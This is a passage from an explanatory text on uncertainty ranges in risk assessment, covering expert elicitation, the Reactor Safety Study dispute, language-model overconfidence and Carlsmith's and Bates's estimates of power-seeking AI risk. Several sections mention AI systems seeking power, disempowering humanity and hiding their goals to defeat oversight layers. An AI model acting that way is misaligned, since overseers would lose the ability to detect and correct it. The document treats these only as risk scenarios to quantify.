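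Both methods combine the same answers from the three experts, and the medians agree, but the choice of method greatly changes the results of the three-factor example. With the median of the percentiles, the middle 90% of results runs from about 0.03% to 1.2% a year, and attempts account for 42% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. With the averaged distribution, the middle 90% runs from about 0.008% to 4.9% a year, and attempts account for 83% of the variance.

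Averaging the distributions is the better choice if the assessor thinks any of the three experts could be right and can't tell which. The experts' ranges give reason for caution because no value lies in all three. At least one expert's 90% range must therefore miss the true value, and at least two must miss it unless it lies in one of the small overlaps. Taking the median of the percentiles hides this conflict and produces a range as narrow as those of experts who are evidently overconfident.

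The median is defensible when an extreme answer probably comes from a mistake, such as misreading the units, and nobody can go back to the expert to check. It also makes sense when the experts have seen the same evidence and differ mainly because they turn it into numbers imprecisely, since averaging their distributions would count that imprecision as uncertainty about the world. It is often best to find out why the experts disagree. If A was thinking of attempts that reach the final stage and C was counting everyone who looks up instructions, neither the median nor the average gives a meaningful range.

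Averaging experts' distributions can produce odd shapes. In Williams and colleagues' study, equal weights produced a distribution with high probabilities near 0.8 and 1 but a low probability near 0.9, which no individual expert would be likely to believe. An alternative, the logarithmic pool, multiplies the densities instead of adding them. For the three experts above, this gives 0.32 to 3.2, the same as the median. If any expert assigns zero probability to a value, the pooled distribution does too. SHELF groups in the study produced narrower distributions than equal weights did, and Williams and colleagues say this could reflect either what the experts learned from one another or shared overconfidence.

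None of these methods removes an error that the experts share. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wilson in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. If the errors of ten equally accurate experts have a correlation of 0.67, averaging their estimates leaves about 70% of a single expert's error variance, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

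### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bands

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, is the subject of the best-known dispute about ranges based partly on judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study, which estimated the risk of accidents at commercial reactors. No commercial reactor had suffered a core meltdown, so the study's staff broke possible accidents into sequences of smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. They used operating data where they could and engineers' judgement elsewhere. They estimated that the result was uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the upper end of the range was 25 times the lower end.

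After criticism from Congress, the commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands, specifically including the factor of five, were too narrow. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics, and a failure to carry all the uncertainties through to the final result. The staff had also studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for differences between the reactors.

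The reviewers called expert judgement itself necessary and appropriate, and compared it to betting on horses, where experienced people's odds match the results remarkably well over time. Engineers had judged the individual steps that could lead to a meltdown, often ones they knew from experience, rather than guessing the probability of a meltdown directly. The reviewers were more worried about events with no record at all, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

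Lewis and colleagues criticized most strongly how the staff combined two estimates of the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the reactor. If each rod fails once in 10,000 times and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion times. If 1% of single failures affect every rod, all three fail once in a million times. The staff treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have reported reasonable bounds without choosing a number between them, and carried the bounds through the calculation.

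Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the industry's side, also found the bands too narrow. Drawing on critiques from the electricity companies' research institute, it concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. If so, the study had exaggerated the danger, but its band was still too narrow to include the better estimate. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the study, agreed that it understated the uncertainty.

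The commission responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. When the study came out, the commission's press release had put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The commission now let staff compare nuclear power with other risks only if they also showed the wide uncertainty, and it barred them from using the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

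But the commission supported wider use of the method, and let staff use the study's estimates to compare designs and accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account. This was reasonable, because a study can get the overall probability badly wrong and still identify the main sources of risk. The study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error were important contributors, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not adjusted its priorities to match. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck and operators misread the situation, leading to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

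The commission later adopted more formal methods of asking experts. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) used them to estimate how often breaks of different sizes would occur in pipes and other reactor parts. The commission needed the estimates because it planned to change its rules on how large a pipe break a plant must be designed to withstand.

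### Language models as experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models for ranges instead. A model can answer thousands of questions with known answers, which makes its calibration much easier to measure than a person's.

The results so far show severe overconfidence. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% confidence intervals on questions that needed rough numerical estimates. On average, the intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time. If the errors were bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and centred on the truth, the intervals would need to be about 2.8 times as wide on that scale to reach 99%. A range from 1 to 10 would have to widen until its upper end was about 570 times its lower end. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they were drawing answers from the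 middle of their distribution and leaving out the tails.

More recent models do not seem to have solved the problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked several leading models for 95% credible intervals for population statistics and again found that far too few contained the truth. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Web search helped some models modestly and made the already accurate ones worse. An assessor who switches to a more capable model may therefore get better central estimates but still get ranges that are much too narrow.

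Both teams corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. In the simplest version of this method, the researcher collects questions with known answers, measures how far the true values fall outside the model's intervals, and widens all future intervals by enough to cover the desired share of true values. Epstein and colleagues reached 99% coverage this way. The average Winkler score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, fell by 54%, so the wider intervals were better overall.

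The correction works if the new questions resemble the ones used to calculate it. That is a reasonable assumption when both sets of questions are about population statistics, but it is doubtful when the new question is how many people would attempt an attack with a future AI system, because few similar questions have known answers. Cooke's seed questions have the same weakness with human experts, although a facilitator can at least ask an expert to explain an answer and check whether the reasoning applies to the new case.

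An assessor can simulate a panel by telling one model to answer as ten different specialists, but all ten answers come from the same training data and are likely to share its errors. The answers may agree because they come from one model rather than because the parameter is well understood, so a range based on their spread could be too narrow. SaferAI has compared simulated experts with human ones on cyberattacks, but a close match would show only that the model reproduces human judgements, including any overconfidence in them.

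## What is assumed inside a range

Once an assessor has settled on a range, from data or from experts, a simulation still requires the shape of the distribution and a rule for whether high values of one parameter tend to come with high values of another. An assessor may make both choices just by accepting a program's default settings. In the three-factor example, these choices can change the average result severalfold without changing the endpoints of any range.

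### Three distributions with the same endpoints

The assessor in the example put the rate of attempts at 0.1 to 10 per million actors per year. At least three common distributions fit that description. A lognormal distribution treats the endpoints as the 5th and 95th percentiles, as the example has done so far. Log-uniform and uniform distributions treat them as hard limits. The log-uniform makes every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so the rate is as likely to be between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. The uniform makes every value equally likely on the ordinary scale.

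| Distribution | Median (per million) | Mean (per million) | Chance of more than 5 per million | Mean incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 | 2.66 | 13% | 0.74% |
| Log-uniform | 1 | 2.15 | 15% | 0.60% |
| Uniform | 5.05 | 5.05 | 51% | 1.4% |

The mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the logarithm, here 1.96. The mean of a log-uniform distribution from a to b is (b − a) / ln(b/a), here 9.9 divided by 4.61. The mean of a uniform distribution is halfway between its limits.

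A uniform distribution from 0.1 to 10 assumes that the rate is ten times as likely to be above 1 as below it, because values from 1 to 10 make up 91% of the range. An assessor makes this assumption even if they chose the distribution because they had no reason to prefer one value to another. The choice of distribution also affects the ranking of inputs. On the logarithmic scale, attempts account for 75% of the variance with the lognormal, 73% with the log-uniform and 54% with the uniform.

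The assessor can find out which shape an expert has in mind by asking one more question, such as how likely the rate is to be above 5 per million. An answer near 50% suggests a roughly uniform distribution, and an answer near 15% suggests one of the other two. Experts should also know whether they are giving limits or percentiles. If the endpoints of the log-uniform are its 5th and 95th percentiles, its mean rises from 2.15 to about 2.5. A uniform distribution with those percentiles would have to start at −0.45, a negative rate.

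### Truncation and tails

By definition, only 5% of the lognormal's probability lies above 10 per million, but the values in that tail average about 21 per million and supply 40% of the mean. The software extrapolated these values from the shape of the curve, and the assessor never discussed them with anyone.

Some assessors truncate the distribution, or cut it off at a chosen value. Discarding every draw outside 0.1 to 10 and drawing again lowers the mean rate from 2.66 to 1.76 per million, and the mean result from 0.74% to about 0.49% a year. Moving each outlying draw to the nearest endpoint instead lowers the mean rate to 2.09 per million. The phrase "truncated at the range" alone could describe either method.

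Truncation makes sense at a real limit, such as 100% for the probability of success. With the example's original range, only about one draw in 2,000 exceeds that limit, so removing those draws changes almost nothing. But truncating at the 95th percentile rules out higher values even though the assessor has allowed a 5% chance that the true value is among them.

The tail can also be too thin. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a new movement will raise the rate to 1,000 per million, or 20 attempts a year. Moving one percentage point of probability to that value from elsewhere in the top 5% raises the mean rate to about 12.4 per million, and the expected number of incidents from 0.0074 to about 0.035 a year. The 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile don't change, so checking them would not reveal the difference. If the average matters, the assessor needs to ask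 what could put the rate far above its range, and how likely that is.

### Correlated parameters

So far, the simulation has drawn attempts and success independently. The table shows how the result changes when their logarithms are correlated but every range and distribution stays the same.

| Correlation | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 0.46% | 0.024% to 1.7% |
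| 0 | 0.2% | 0.74% | 0.014% to 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.009% to 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.006% to 6.8% |

A positive correlation makes the two parameters more likely to be both high or both low in the same draw. These effects balance on the logarithmic scale, so the median doesn't change. On the ordinary scale, the increase in the high results is much larger than the decrease in the low ones, so the mean rises. With lognormal inputs, the correlation multiplies the mean by exp(ρσ₁σ₂), where ρ is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms. For a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 1.63.

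Correlation also makes the inputs harder to rank. At a correlation of 0.5, about 27% of the variance of the logarithm comes from attempts and success varying together, so it cannot be attributed to either input alone. Shares of variance calculated by assuming independence would omit it.

There is good reason to expect the success rate and the number of attempts to be positively correlated. If nobody knows how useful a future AI system will be to attackers, a more useful system would probably raise both, since people are more willing to try something that seems likely to work. But the correlation could also be weaker than this suggests, or negative. A rise in attempts might lead defenders to improve their protections, and a group that expects to succeed on its first attempt has no need to plan five.

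Even if the assessor knows every average exactly, the estimate can be wrong because skilled actors may be more likely to try. Suppose a tenth of the 20,000 actors would succeed 55% of the time and the rest only 5% of the time. The average actor then succeeds 10% of the time, as in the example. If everyone is equally likely to try, 10% of attempts succeed and the incident rate is 0.2% a year. If the skilled tenth make half of all attempts, 30% of attempts succeed and the incident rate is 0.6% a year.

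People with more skill, money or patience may well be more likely to try, because they can see a realistic way to succeed. They may also have careers to lose, which would make them less likely to try. Models of bioterrorism face the same uncertainty about how capability relates to willingness. The assessor can avoid part of the problem by defining the parameter as the success rate of an average attempt, not of an average person. A laboratory study of volunteers measures something closer to the success rate of an average person.

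### Bounds that need no shape or correlation

An assessor who can't defend a particular distribution or correlation can calculate bounds that hold for all of them. The simplest way is interval arithmetic. For a product of positive ranges, this means multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together, which gave 0.003% to 12.6% a year for the three-factor example.

If the endpoints are hard limits, the result must lie inside that interval. If they are 5th and 95th percentiles, the result can fall outside it, but it can exceed 12.6% only if at least one parameter is above its 95th percentile. The chance that the result exceeds 12.6% is therefore at most 15%, however the three parameters are related. For independent lognormals, it is one in 190.

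Interval arithmetic gives needlessly wide answers when the same unknown appears twice. Suppose attackers succeed between 5% and 15% of the time without an AI system, and the system doubles that rate. The rate with AI is then 10% to 30%. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives an uplift between −5 and 25 percentage points, although the true uplift must be between 5 and 15. The −5 comes from subtracting the highest rate without AI from the lowest rate with it, and those two rates can't occur together.

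A probability box, or p-box, uses more of what the assessor knows. It consists of an upper and a lower curve, which give the highest and lowest probability that the parameter is at or below each value. Any distribution that fits between the curves is possible. Suppose the assessor accepts 0.1, 1 and 10 per million as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for attempts, and is sure that the rate is between zero and 100. The lowest possible mean puts each block of probability at the bottom of its interval:

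0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 1.0

The highest puts each block at the top:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 10.0

So the mean is between 1 and 10 per million. Half of the upper figure comes from the assumed maximum of 100, and without a maximum the mean would have no upper bound.

P-boxes can also allow for an unknown relationship between parameters, but the bounds become much wider. If the assessor keeps the three lognormal distributions but permits any dependence among them, the 5th percentile of the result could be as low as about 0.001% a year, and the 95th can be no higher than about 37%. These bounds differ by a factor of roughly 35,000, compared with 200 under independence. Such bounds are useful when they all fall on the same side of a threshold, because then nobody has to argue about the shapes of the distributions. When they don't, the assessor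 may do better to defend a limited range for the correlation. For example, correlations from 0 to 0.7 between attempts and success give means from 0.74% to about 1.5%.

### Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities

Assumptions about shape and correlation can accumulate more in a long chain of steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The report divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

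| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect the world | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
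| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

These numbers can be multiplied even if the steps are correlated, because the probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. But Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Someone who really pictures a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage might give the next step a much higher probability.

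*What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a "Swiss cheese" model of AI risk, in which a catastrophe happens only if every layer of protection fails. One layer is alignment, where the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, and another is oversight, where people reliably detect and disable systems with dangerous goals. If each layer's failure probability is not conditional on the other layers failing, the chance of catastrophe depends on both how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% if they tend to fail together. A system that could hide its goals might defeat several layers at once.

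Carlsmith also tried low and high estimates for his six steps and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps averaging 46% multiply to about 1%, and six averaging 86% multiply to about 40%, so fairly modest disagreements about each step produce a fortyfold difference in the result. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, but he notes that it missed some kinds of correlation. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

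The number of steps may also bias the estimate. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Carlsmith condensed the argument into three steps, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts this removes the bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every step being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

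### How *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced the point estimates

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates replaced the single numbers in Carlsmith's chain with distributions. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest in which the philanthropic Future Fund invited arguments about its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

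Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that someone had invented AGI, set no deadline, and distinguished an AI system that escapes control from one that people deliberately direct to cause a catastrophe. The average answers ranged from 57% for the AI's power growing until it disempowers humanity to 97% for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of these averages was 18.7%, fairly close to the average of 23.2% when respondents estimated the overall risk directly.

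The simulation used a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no alien civilisations. To avoid certainties, Bates first changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. For each of the six steps, the computer then picked one respondent at random and used that person's answer. It multiplied the six answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times.

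| Result of the survey or simulation | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the average answers | 18.7% |
| Mean of the simulated risks | about 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of the simulated risks | 1.6% |
| Simulations with a risk below 3% | about half |
| Simulations with a risk of 50% or more | about 5% |

Bates concludes that people interested in AI risk have overestimated it, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates argues that low and high answers don't cancel out when multiplied together. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and a final step of 100% leaves it unchanged.

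### Why the typical result is below the mean

Two imaginary respondents show the mechanism, one who answers 90% to each of the six questions and one who answers 30%. The average answer to each question is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. If the computer picks a respondent at random for each step, the mean of the products is also 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. But the median product, which comes from three high answers and three low ones, is only 2.0%, and about two thirds of the products are below the mean. A few combinations with five or six high answers pull the mean up.

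Replacing point estimates with independent distributions therefore doesn't lower the mean, but shows that most results are below it. Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from how Bates averaged the numbers.

The averages behind the 18.7% are geometric means of odds. For example, 90% and 99% are odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, whose geometric mean is about 30 to 1, or 96.8%. The ordinary average is 94.5%. Averaging this way gives results further from 50% than ordinary averaging does, so it raised most of the step probabilities, which were high, and lowered the final figure, because most of the simulated risks were small. Using ordinary averages for each step reduces the product from 18.7% to about 9.7%, which is also the mean of the simulation. The remaining fall, to 1.6%, is the difference between that mean and a more typical value.

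Bates ran several checks. When he used only the self-described experts' estimates, or an adjusted set of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of simulations gave a risk below 3%. Merging the six steps into four made very low results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. When the steps varied by no more than 1% around Carlsmith's numbers, the simulation reproduced his estimate. These checks support the claim that wide distributions produce a skewed result, but they all multiply independently drawn values.

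### Correlated steps

Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For instance, if AGI arrives through a detailed simulation of a human brain, it might arrive at a different time and also be easier to align with human values. The method can't represent such a link because it picks each answer independently of the others.

With the two imaginary respondents, the effect is large. If the computer keeps each person's answers together, the risk is either 53% or 0.07%, with a mean of 27%, compared with 4.7% when it mixes them. Critics of the essay suspected something similar in the real survey, since a person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gave a mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. Mixing the answers had therefore cut the mean by almost half but the geometric mean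 by less than a third. (Some people skipped questions, so the comparison is not exact.)

Bates replied that an error of this size hardly matters when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, and that most results would still be low. This is a fair defence of the skewed shape but a poor one of the mean, which someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would probably want. Whether mixing respondents' answers is a mistake also depends on why the answers are correlated. If some respondents are simply optimistic by temperament, mixing removes part of a bias. If they share a considered view, for example that alignment is easy and misbehaving systems would therefore be easy to correct, mixing creates combinations of answers that nobody believes.

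### Whose uncertainty the simulation samples

The survey asked for one number per question, so the simulation samples the disagreement between respondents but not each respondent's own uncertainty. If all 42 had answered 50% because each thought the step was either almost certain or almost impossible, the simulation would treat the probability as known to be exactly 50%. If half of them had misread the question, it would treat their mistaken answers as possible values of the probability. Bates admits that some questions were ambiguous and that some respondents wanted to give distributions with two peaks but could not.

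A few people can also have a large influence, because one very low answer makes every product that includes it very small. After a critic suggested leaving out the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, Bates reran the simulation and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so this headline figure depends heavily on who happened to reply. Bates doubted that anyone knows these probabilities well enough to discard the low answers, and pointed out that even after a clinical trial, the interval around a cancer drug's estimated benefit often includes zero. This may justify a wide distribution, but it doesn't show that the low answers in a small online survey are the correct lower tail.

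The sample is probably also biased in the other direction. Bates recruited people who were already interested in AI risk, and Carlsmith, discussing his own estimate, says that most people he talks to about the subject are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. Mixing the respondents' answers more thoroughly can't correct this bias, because it doesn't add the views of people who never took part.

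### Mean, median and the headline figure

Critics objected most strongly to the 1.6%. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. So if the simulation is right, that probability can't be 1.6%. It would be the average risk over all the simulations, which is about 9.7%.

Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, and some of the critics agreed, but Bates put more weight on the distribution than on any average. Bates argues that if the risk is low, the world might need only the sort of precautions that governments take against natural pandemics, but if it is high, giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI might be justified. A plan for the average risk might suit neither case. Bates therefore recommends spending more to find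 out whether the risk is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower them.

This is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, but only if research can separate the two kinds of world before anyone has to act. Until then, a decision maker must allow for both, and whether to use the mean or the median depends on the decision. The distribution also covers only uncertainty about the six numbers. Bates notes that the chain assumes a single AGI, but containing one system might not mean containing the next. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

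## When a range changes the verdict

In the dispute over Bates's essay, the geometric mean of the simulated risks was below the Future Fund's 3% mark, while the ordinary mean was well above it. A verdict can also change when an assessor adjusts only the width of one range.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.5% a year for the three-factor example. The table shows the results of four possible rules, first with the original range for attempts (0.1 to 10 in a million) and then with a narrower one (about 0.32 to 3.2 in a million).

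| The system passes if | Original range | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| the median is below 0.5% | 0.2%: pass | 0.2%: pass |
| the mean is below 0.5% | 0.74%: fail | 0.36%: pass |
| the 95th percentile is below 0.5% | 2.9%: fail | 1.2%: fail |
| the chance of exceeding 0.5% is at most 25% | 29%: fail | 20%: pass |

The median stays the same because both ranges have the same centre on a logarithmic scale, but the mean halves because the narrower range has much less probability in its upper tail. If the pass rule uses the mean, the width of this one range determines whether the system passes.

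The verdict changes when the upper end of the range for attempts is about 35 times its lower end. By the formula for a lognormal mean, a median of 0.2% gives a mean of 0.5% when σ², the variance of the result's logarithm, is about 1.83. Actors and success contribute 0.67 of this, and the remaining 1.17 for attempts corresponds to the 35-fold range. An assessor who believes the median for attempts is right to within a factor of five either way will pass the system, while one who believes it is right only to within a factor of seven will fail it. Evidence about would-be attackers is very unlikely to be precise enough to show which factor is correct.

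### Break-even values

A sensitivity ranking doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show which parameters can change the verdict. Attempts account for 75% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, but moving them across their whole range takes the result only from 0.02% to 2%, so the system would pass every time if the limit were 5% a year. The number of actors accounts for only 7% of the variance, but with a limit of 0.3% it could change the verdict on its own, because 30,000 actors would be enough and the range goes up to 40,000.

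Break-even analysis tests the conclusion directly. The assessor holds every other parameter at its central value, finds the value of the remaining one at which the result equals the threshold, and checks whether that value lies inside the plausible range. With the limit of 0.5%, each parameter has to rise to 2.5 times its median:

| Parameter | Break-even value | 90% range | Chance that the true value is higher |
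|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 50,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 | 1.5% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2.5 in a million | 0.1 to 10 in a million | 26% |
| Probability of success | 25% | about 3.2% to 32% | 10% |

The first two columns don't depend on the range of the parameter in question. A reader who distrusts the assessor's range for attempts can ignore it and ask only whether capable people make more than 2.5 attempts per million a year. That question is much easier to argue about than the correct shape of a distribution.

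Each break-even value assumes that the other parameters stay at their central values, which is a weakness. If the true success rate is 20%, the break-even value for attempts drops from 2.5 to 1.25 in a million. If all three central values are too low by the same proportion, the true values have to be only 36% higher to reach the limit. That means about 27,000 actors, 1.36 attempts in a million and a success rate of 13.6%. All of these values are well inside the ranges, so an assessor who reported only the table would make the verdict look more robust than it is.

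Economists use a similar quantity, the breakdown point, which measures how large an error in the assumptions must be to overturn a finding. Masten and Poirier (2022) show that, for some measures of the influence of omitted variables, reversing the sign of an estimated effect can take far less influence than reducing the effect to zero. This can happen if the estimate jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero. An assessor whose model has jumps or turning points should therefore search the whole range for every value that changes the verdict and report the nearest one.

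### The probability of exceeding the limit

An assessor can also report how likely the result is to be above the limit. In a simulation this is the share of draws above it. If the result is lognormal, the probability is

P(result > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where t is the threshold, m the median and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With the original ranges, ln(0.5/0.2) is 0.92 and σ is 1.62, so the probability is about 29%. With the narrower range for attempts, σ is 1.08 and the probability is about 20%. These figures express the assessor's doubt about the underlying rate. They aren't the chance of an incident, which is below 1% a year on average in both cases.

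Widening a range around a fixed median moves the probability of exceeding the limit towards 50% from either side. If the limit were 0.1%, which is below the median, the wider range for attempts would lower this probability from 74% to 67%, although the mean would still double. Wider ranges are therefore more cautious only under some decision rules.

The probability of exceedance also doesn't measure how far above the limit the result might be. In the earlier example, a new movement could raise attempts to 1,000 per million. Including that possibility would raise the mean almost fivefold but hardly change the chance of exceeding 0.5%, because nearly all the affected draws were already above the limit. A regulator who cares about catastrophes needs the mean or the upper percentiles as well.

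### Searching for the combinations that reverse the verdict

Break-even analysis covers one parameter at a time, and a probability of exceedance doesn't identify the circumstances in which the system fails. Analysts can look for those circumstances using robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed for long-term policy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed choice and look for futures in which it fails, whereas in a conventional analysis the parties first agree on how likely each future is and then calculate the best choice.

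*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) describes the procedure. The analyst picks candidate strategies, tests them in many plausible futures, finds clusters of futures in which they do badly, and weighs the drawbacks of hedging against those futures. A strategy is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

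An early application compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, both, and neither. The researchers took plausible ranges for the model's 30 uncertain inputs from published economic estimates and also required the model to reproduce about fifty years of economic history. They searched for the most varied set of input combinations that met both conditions and found 1,611 futures, in which mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of tax and subsidy held up best. That result also depended on the ranges, but the historical requirement ruled out many input combinations that the ranges alone would have allowed.

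Analysts call the search for bad clusters scenario discovery. As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, the analyst looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs that picks out the cases in which the policy misses its goal. *Coverage* is the share of all the failing cases that fall inside the box, and *density* is the share of cases inside the box that fail. A larger box usually has higher coverage and lower density. In the three-factor example, the simplest boxes set a lower limit on attempts alone:

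| Box: attempts per million actors above | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 40% | 92% |

Someone who wants early warning might choose the box in the top row, which includes almost all the failures but also many false alarms. Someone who has to justify an expensive restriction might prefer the box in the bottom row.

With many inputs, a computer has to find the box. A common algorithm starts with all the cases and repeatedly removes a thin slice at one end of one input, choosing slices whose removal raises the density. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates this on 882 simulated cases, 89 of which are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of them of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. The box also limits six inputs, which makes it hard to explain to a decision maker.

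Analysts can also use a box or a break-even value as a signpost that tells a decision maker when to change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early and respond quickly as conditions change. Rare attacks make poor signposts, though. At the break-even value of 2.5 in a million, the 20,000 actors would make one attempt every 20 years, so a regulator waiting for attempts to rise would wait decades. The regulator would need to track something more frequent, such as blocked equipment purchases, and have a reason to believe that it rises and falls with attempts.

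### Choosing without probabilities

Some analysts using this method assign no probabilities to the futures, but they still face arguments about ranges. Suppose a company can pay $5 million a year for a safeguard that prevents every incident, and that each incident would cost $1 billion. The safeguard then pays for itself if the incident rate is above 0.5% a year, a threshold determined by the costs.

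The company decides to minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what its choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same future. It considers the low and high ends of the range for attempts and keeps the other parameters at their medians. With the original range, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of between $0.2 million and $20 million a year. The company buys the safeguard because its largest regret is then $4.8 million, at the low end, compared with $15 million, at the high end, if it goes without.

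With the narrower range, the expected cost of not buying is between about $0.6 million and $6.3 million. The largest regret from buying is then $4.4 million and the largest from not buying is $1.3 million, so the company doesn't buy. Changing only the width of the range reversed the decision, as it did under the rule based on the mean. The endpoints arguably matter more without probabilities, since the calculation uses nothing else about the range.

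### Whether narrowing a range is worth the cost

If a verdict depends on a range, the assessor may want to pay for research that would narrow it. The value of information is the amount by which the research would be expected to improve the decision. To calculate it for one parameter, the assessor

1. finds the best choice, and its expected cost, with present knowledge;
2. finds the best choice for each value that the parameter might turn out to have, with the other parameters still uncertain;
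3. averages the costs of those choices over the parameter's distribution; and
4. subtracts this average from the cost in step 1.

If the company above now minimises its expected cost for one year, it pays $5 million for the safeguard, because going without it has an expected cost of $7.4 million under the original ranges. If it knew the true rate of attempts, it would skip the safeguard whenever that rate was below about 1.8 in a million, which has about a two-in-three chance of being the case. This threshold is lower than the break-even value of 2.5 in a million because the number of actors and their chance of success are still uncertain, which raises the mean cost. Averaged over all possible rates, knowing the true rate would save the company $2.1 million.

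| What the company learns exactly | Value with the original ranges | Value with the narrower range for attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Attempts per actor | $2.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Probability of success | $0.7 million | $0.6 million |
| All three | $2.5 million | $1.1 million |

These values are upper limits, since no real study gives an exact answer. They put the parameters in the same order as the shares of variance do, but the two orders can differ. If no possible finding about a parameter would change the company's decision, studying it is worth nothing to the company, however large its share of the variance. The values also can't be added together, because once the company knows the rate of attempts, it has less to gain from learning the other parameters.

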